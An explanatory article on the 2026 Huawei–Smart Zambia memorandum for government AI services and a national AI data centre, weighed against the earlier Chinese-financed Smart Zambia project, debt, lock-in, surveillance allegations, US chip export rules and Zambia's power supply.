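Huawei built a national data centre for Zambia in the 2010s with a loan from a Chinese state bank. The Zambian government later defaulted on its foreign debt and cancelled what remained of a much larger second phase. The memorandum that Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute signed on 26 May 2026 is a second attempt, and the earlier project is the best guide to what could go wrong.

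### What the two sides signed

The memorandum covers AI-powered services in all 25 ministries, training for 5,000 people by 2028 and a national AI data centre. Percy Chinyama, who heads the institute, also listed technology transfer. Neither side appears to have published the text, so this account of the terms relies on speeches and press reports, which are vague.

"AI-powered services" could mean a chatbot that answers questions about passports, or software that flags suspicious customs declarations. None of the reports names a service, a first ministry or a budget. The training target is about 160 people a month until the end of 2028, which is easy if a short online course counts but ambitious if each person has to earn a professional certificate. ITWeb Africa describes the trainees as ICT (information and communication technology) professionals, while Biometric Update describes them as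 young Zambians who will train over the next three years, which would run past 2028.

The disagreement over the data centre matters more. Developing Telecoms' *SMART Zambia and Huawei support AI data centre development* (2026) and Open Zambia's *Smart Zambia and Huawei Sign MoU on National AI Data Centre* (2026) describe something between Chinyama's feasibility study and the joint investment described by Vice President Mutale Nalumango's office.

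| Report | What the two sides would do about the data centre |
|---|---|
| ITWeb Africa, from Chinyama | Carry out a joint feasibility study |
| Developing Telecoms | Jointly support its development |
| Open Zambia | Support co-investment in it |
| Zambia Monitor, from Nalumango | Support co-investment in "a local facility" |
| Biometric Update, from Nalumango's office | Co-invest to build it |
| Lusaka Times | Co-invest in it |

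Both versions can be true if the two sides hope to invest and have agreed to do a study first. This is the most likely explanation, because companies rarely commit money before they know what a building would cost.

"Co-investment" also doesn't specify what each side would contribute. Huawei could pay cash for shares, supply equipment, or help arrange a Chinese loan to the government, though a loan would be ordinary borrowing. If Huawei supplied equipment, its stake in the data centre would depend on the prices it charged, so inflated prices would give it a larger stake for the same machines.

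By early December 2026, neither side had announced a site, size, cost or completion date. For scale, a 5 MW data centre would cost $45 million to $75 million at common prices, without chips. Filling it with about 1,150 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, at the $60,000 each that Cassava expects to pay, would add $69 million. Zambia has a $100 million World Bank loan for digital projects, but that money is for fibre-optic cable, connections to 500 government institutions and four million digital identity documents.

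The government may not need anything that large. If every ministry had its own air-cooled server with eight advanced GPUs, the 25 servers together would draw less than 0.4 MW. They could probably fit in a room at an existing data centre, and a good feasibility study would compare that option with a new building.

### The first Smart Zambia project

In March 2015 President Edgar Lungu's government signed a concessional loan agreement with the Export-Import Bank of China, on easier terms than the market offers. Huawei became the main contractor. *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with officials and industry professionals in Lusaka between 2016 and 2023.

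Phase one covered a data centre at the headquarters of ZICTA, the telecoms regulator, and a training centre in Ndola. According to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia smartens up with new national data centre*, the Chinese ambassador said at the unveiling that Huawei had finished the data centre in less than two years. The article puts the cost of phase one at $75 million, while Li gives a little over $65 million. The higher figure may include a computer assembly plant, which ITWeb Africa's *Zambia's US$75m datacentre commercialisation project confirmed* listed as part of phase one while construction was under way. By the unveiling, the government had moved the plant to a later phase.

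It isn't clear how many data centres Huawei completed. ITWeb Africa described one, with two more to follow in later phases. According to a press release, TechTrends' *Huawei unveils new ZICTA National Data Centre*, the loan funded three. Huawei describes its design as three data centres in two cities, an arrangement that normally pairs two nearby sites with a distant backup. Huawei may have built one main building and smaller backup sites in phase one, which would explain the different counts.

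The main centre could store 3 petabytes (3 million gigabytes), about as much as 125 of the largest ordinary hard disks of the mid-2020s. It was meant to host government systems and, for a fee, private companies' data, and nobody described it as a place to train AI models.

Phase two was five times as expensive, at $333.2 million. It included a national broadband network, online government services, an electronic customs system and another data centre. In 2022 the new government of President Hakainde Hichilema cancelled the part of the loan that the bank had not yet paid out. Li does not say how much had already been spent on construction, so some of phase two may have been built.

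Zambia does have working digital systems. Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer, told the May congress that a network linking government offices, a system for exchanging data between them and the online portal ZamPortal had laid the foundation for new services. It is hard to tell how much of this work the Chinese loan funded.

Li's interviews raise more serious doubts about how the government bought the system. The contract had no clear delivery schedule, and the national procurement authority approved it only after it was signed. A finance ministry employee considered Huawei's prices inflated and cited an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users. That is about $208 a user, or roughly four years of a basic commercial email account at $4 a month, which is high but not absurd if the price included servers and several years of support. The same employee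 thought Zamtel, the state telecoms company, could have done the work for much less, but nobody raised these concerns formally because the president wanted the project.

Several of Li's interviewees believed that Lungu wanted something to show voters before the 2016 election, and some alleged that senior ministers received informal commissions. Li gives no documents to support these anonymous allegations. The 2026 memorandum also came shortly before an election, due on 13 August. The timing proves nothing about the motives behind it, but officials will again find it awkward to criticise a project that the vice president has publicly praised.

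### Debt

Zambia stopped paying its foreign bondholders in November 2020. It then applied for relief under the Common Framework, a G20 scheme in which a country's government creditors negotiate together. Talks were slow, partly because China was the largest of those creditors. Long after the default, Zambia's treasury secretary said Chinese officials were discussing the matter among themselves, the China-Global South Project reported. In June 2023 the government creditors agreed to restructure $6.3 billion. Zambia owed about $4.1 billion of that to the Export-Import Bank of China, which had financed Smart Zambia.

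Youth Village Zambia's *Zambia Strengthens Economic Ties with China Through High-Level Post-Budget Dialogue* quotes the president of the Chinese chamber of commerce as saying that Zambia had restructured 94% of its external debt by the 2026 budget. Restructuring mostly means paying later and at lower interest, so the country still owes most of the money and has limited room for another large loan.

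Smart Zambia was a small part of Zambia's debt problem, however, and the country would almost certainly have defaulted even without it. Li cites a Boston University database that records $9.52 billion in Chinese loan commitments to Zambia from 2000 to 2024, including $962 million for digital projects. The two phases of Smart Zambia total about $400 million, or 4% of the $9.52 billion, and that counts money the bank never paid out.

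The memorandum creates no debt by itself. The risk would come from a later financing agreement, especially if a Chinese state bank offered a loan tied to Huawei's equipment. A low interest rate can make such a loan look cheap, but the borrower gives up the chance to compare prices. Repaid in equal yearly instalments over ten years, a $60 million system financed at 2% interest costs more than a $45 million one at 5%.

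Zambia has shown that it can refuse a project, as when finance ministry officials helped persuade Hichilema's office to cancel the rest of phase two. Li points out that cancelling had a diplomatic downside, because Zambia needed Chinese lenders to agree to the wider debt restructuring at the time. In October 2023 a delegation went to Beijing to renegotiate a separate $273 million digital television project. It asked for relief on about $13 million of debts, but the Chinese contractor, StarTimes, promised only to consider it.

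### Technical lock-in

A customer is locked in when switching suppliers would cost so much that it stays despite poor service or rising prices. Smart Zambia made this likely from the start because Huawei supplied all of the data centres, the cloud platform, the backup system and the training. If the tax authority stored its records in a Huawei database and built an AI tool on Huawei's cloud, it would have to copy the records, rewrite the parts of the tool that depend on Huawei's software, retrain its engineers and run both systems until the new one worked in order to leave.

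The memorandum would extend this. Chinyama told the congress that Huawei's cloud and AI infrastructure "will be integrated within Zambia's government digital ecosystem", Zambia Monitor reported. At the same event, Musenge warned that "dependence on external technical expertise is a form of digital sovereignty risk". Huawei is the obvious example, though Musenge did not name it and was talking about expertise rather than equipment.

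Training is meant to produce Zambian engineers who can run the system themselves. They would reduce the need for foreign staff and give Zambia more control over the system's operation, which is one of the most important layers of sovereignty. But the 5,000 trainees will learn at Huawei's academy, and engineers who know mainly Huawei's products will tend to recommend them. The programme could therefore make Zambia more dependent on Huawei's technology even as it reduces the need for Huawei's employees.

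Competition offers Zambia some protection. Li's *The China Question in Zambia's Digital Development* reports that Huawei, ZTE and StarTimes compete so fiercely that they lobby ministries to reopen each other's contracts. But choosing ZTE over Huawei would still leave the country dependent on China. Liquid, part of the Cassava group, is an alternative to the Chinese companies. It has also signed a memorandum with the government and plans a data centre in the country for local businesses and hyperscalers, according to ITWeb Africa's *Liquid to launch new data centre in Zambia*.

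The television project shows the risk of a joint venture with a contractor and the state's power over it. In 2016 StarTimes and the national broadcaster jointly set up TopStar to distribute television signals, which gave the Chinese contractor a part in running the network as well as building it. Zambian officials grew unhappy with how much control StarTimes had, and in 2019 they deported TopStar's Chinese chief executive, officially for abusive language. Replacing the equipment would take a government longer than expelling a manager. If Zambia and Huawei co-invest in an AI data centre, they will need to settle in advance who runs it.

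Staff turnover in the government is another weakness. According to a 2024 estimate, Hichilema's administration had removed more than 300 civil servants, including 76 directors, and newly appointed officials told Li that they had inherited poor records of Smart Zambia. Officials who don't know what the state bought last time will struggle to judge Huawei's next offer.

### The surveillance allegations

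In August 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped the governments of Zambia and Uganda spy on political opponents. The Zambian case concerned bloggers who ran a news site critical of Lungu. According to unnamed security officials, two Huawei experts working in a surveillance unit at ZICTA helped get into the bloggers' phones and Facebook pages, and tracked their locations so that police could arrest them.

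Huawei rejected the allegations completely, saying that it had never engaged in hacking and that its code of conduct forbids employees to compromise customers' data. The Zambian government also denied the story. The newspaper reported no evidence that executives in China had known of or approved the work, or that anything special about Huawei's technology had made it possible.

The account is detailed enough to take seriously, but most of it comes from anonymous officials and no court has tested it. Later retellings add little. *How China Built its Technosphere in Zambia* (Weber, 2026) places the Huawei employees in a training centre, whereas the original report placed them inside the regulator. Weber's newsletter also repeats the allegation without Huawei's denial.

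Deployment of a wider surveillance system under Smart Zambia had stalled by 2020 and never went beyond a few pilot areas, according to Li, and Hichilema's officials saw plans to expand it in Lusaka as politically risky. But Weber reports that ZTE finished a separate "safe city" project in 2022, with a national command centre and eleven regional ones. Zambia's surveillance tools may not all come from China. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified Zambia as a likely customer of Circles, a phone-surveillance company with Israeli roots.

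The allegation is that a supplier helped the government it worked for. Storing data in Zambia would not prevent such help, and a central platform holding records from 25 ministries could make it easier. Hichilema, who led the opposition in 2019, has reason to understand this problem. The safeguards would have to be domestic, such as court orders and logs of who looked up which records.

Access by the Chinese state is a separate worry. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that data from the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had flowed to servers in Shanghai every night. China denied it. Huawei had supplied some of the building's equipment, but that doesn't show that the company took part in any transfer.

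Weber also argues that Chinese pressure led Zambia to cancel RightsCon, a large digital rights conference, on 29 April 2026. It was due to take place at the Mulungushi International Conference Centre, which China had refurbished. Four weeks after the cancellation, Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute signed their memorandum in the same building. If Weber is right, the cancellation is evidence of Beijing's influence over the Zambian government, but not direct evidence about Huawei's conduct.

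Michael Zhuang, Huawei's regional vice-president for enterprise sales, made the company's case for trust at a government technology summit in Johannesburg in July, defining trusted AI as "data localisation, end-to-end security and deep local partnerships" (Huawei, 2026). Storing data locally would not by itself stop an administrator abroad from reading it.

### Huawei's AI chips and American rules

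No report specifies which chips the data centre would use. Huawei makes its own Ascend chips and has good reason to offer them, because American restrictions make it very hard for the company to supply NVIDIA's.

Ascend chips can handle demanding AI work. The main model of 2025, the 910C, was slower than NVIDIA's best chips, so Huawei compensated by connecting 384 of them in a system called CloudMatrix. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that this system did about 1.7 times as much work as a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs but drew almost four times as much power, which means it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same computing. Huawei planned to release faster chips, the Ascend 950 series, in 2026.

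A shortage of Huawei chips may limit the project. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Kessler had an interest in making the controls look effective, and Huawei planned to produce many more in 2026. Even on Kessler's figure, 2,000 chips for Zambia would have been 1% of a year's output. Huawei could supply that many to a customer it considered important, although Chinese companies would be competing for them.

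The legal problem is harder. On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without its permission could break American export law. It reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology to design or produce the chips without the required licence, and that anyone who knowingly uses such a product shares in the violation. The department's first announcement applied this to use "anywhere in the world". It soon dropped those words, but the guidance was still in force at the end of 2025. The same reasoning would probably cover newer Ascend chips.

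Washington is unlikely to prosecute a Zambian ministry, but the guidance could still deter others the project needs, such as an American software supplier or a bank that handles dollar payments. The matter has proved sensitive in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced a week after the guidance appeared that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI system. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

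NVIDIA's chips are the main alternative. At the end of 2025 a Zambian-owned company, like a Nigerian one, could usually have bought them without a US licence. But Huawei is on a US trade blacklist, so any sale in which it is the buyer, middleman or user requires a licence. If Huawei owns part of the data centre or installs the computers, Zambia may in practice have to use Ascend chips. The government could keep the option of using NVIDIA chips by hiring Huawei only for the building, power and cooling, and buying the servers separately. Lawyers would have to check that Huawei played no part in the purchase.

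This makes the choice of partner for the feasibility study more important than it looks. A study that Huawei helps write is unlikely to recommend a rival's chips, and few outsiders would trust its assessment of the American rules to be neutral.

### Electricity after the 2024 drought

Zambia gets more than four-fifths of its electricity from hydropower. In 2024 a severe drought left Lake Kariba, the reservoir behind one of the country's largest dams, with too little water to run the turbines normally. Some households had power for only three hours a day. A data centre in Lusaka would have needed diesel generators for most of that period.

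The electricity supply was much better by September 2026. On 24 September, a 100 MW solar plant at Maamba sent its first power to the grid, and Arnold Simwaba, a senior energy ministry official, said the government expected no load-shedding (planned power cuts) that year. The next day, the companies Exergy and Mercuria announced $250 million for power stations and transmission lines. *Zambia’s brighter energy outlook* (2026), an editorial in the state-owned Times of Zambia, welcomed the improvement. Oeil d'Afrique's *Délestage en Zambie* (2026) was more cautious and attributed the government's expectation mainly to the lake, which was far fuller than a year earlier.

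That caution is justified for a building that should last 20 years. The Maamba plant produces 100 MW in strong sun, but it probably averages 20 to 25 MW over day and night. A hall the size of Kasi Cloud's first one would draw almost 9 MW around the clock, so the plant could supply two or three such halls, but only with enough batteries for the night. Another good rainy season would help the government keep its promise, but the grid would still be vulnerable to the next drought.

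A small government data centre would be easier to protect. The 25 servers in the earlier example would draw perhaps 0.6 MW with cooling, which a single large generator can supply. The power supply also affects the choice of chips. If Huawei's machines need twice as much electricity for the same work, Zambia would have to buy twice as much generating and backup capacity.

### What followed the signing

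In August, Zambia and China opened talks on broader AI cooperation, covering infrastructure, skills and applications suited to local needs. Senior Zambian officials attached sovereignty conditions (Whitehead, 2026, *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*). At a seminar on the same subject, Chinese representatives proposed bringing AI courses into Zambian universities, and Chinyama said AI's value lay in building local capacity (Zambia Monitor, *China reaffirms support for Zambia’s digital transformation*).

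Musenge had already said in May that every AI system in government must fit the national digital architecture, safeguard data sovereignty and be secure by design. Huawei could agree to these general requirements without changing much. Conditions would be stronger if a contract required Zambian staff to hold the administrator accounts and encryption keys, limited remote access from abroad, and guaranteed that the government could move its data and models to another supplier.

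Education has moved fastest. *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Africa's first AI-focused Confucius Institute opened on 26 October at Mulungushi University in Central Province. Confucius Institutes are Chinese-funded centres that usually teach language and culture. On 2 November, Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute launched a training programme in Lusaka for officials, policymakers and technical experts. Its subjects include national AI strategy, large language models and AI data centres, according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). Xinhua does not say how many people are taking part or whether they count towards the 5,000.

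Officials who learn about AI data centres from Huawei may soon have to decide whether to buy one from it. The training could still be useful, because officials who understand rack density and cooling will ask better questions as buyers. Zambia would benefit from also sending them to a course run by an organisation that doesn't sell data centres or equipment for them.

There is little sign of progress on the data centre. Zambian and Chinese officials discussed digital infrastructure again at a meeting between the ambassador and a director at the technology ministry, but ITWeb Africa's *Zambia, China deepen digital ties* mentions no decision on the project. On 26 November Huawei (2026) announced a white paper on designing and building AI data centres across Africa, but it is a general framework, not a plan for Lusaka. By early December, neither Huawei nor the Smart Zambia Institute had announced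 the results of a feasibility study or confirmed that one had begun. Such a study can reasonably take six months, so the lack of news doesn't mean that the project has failed.
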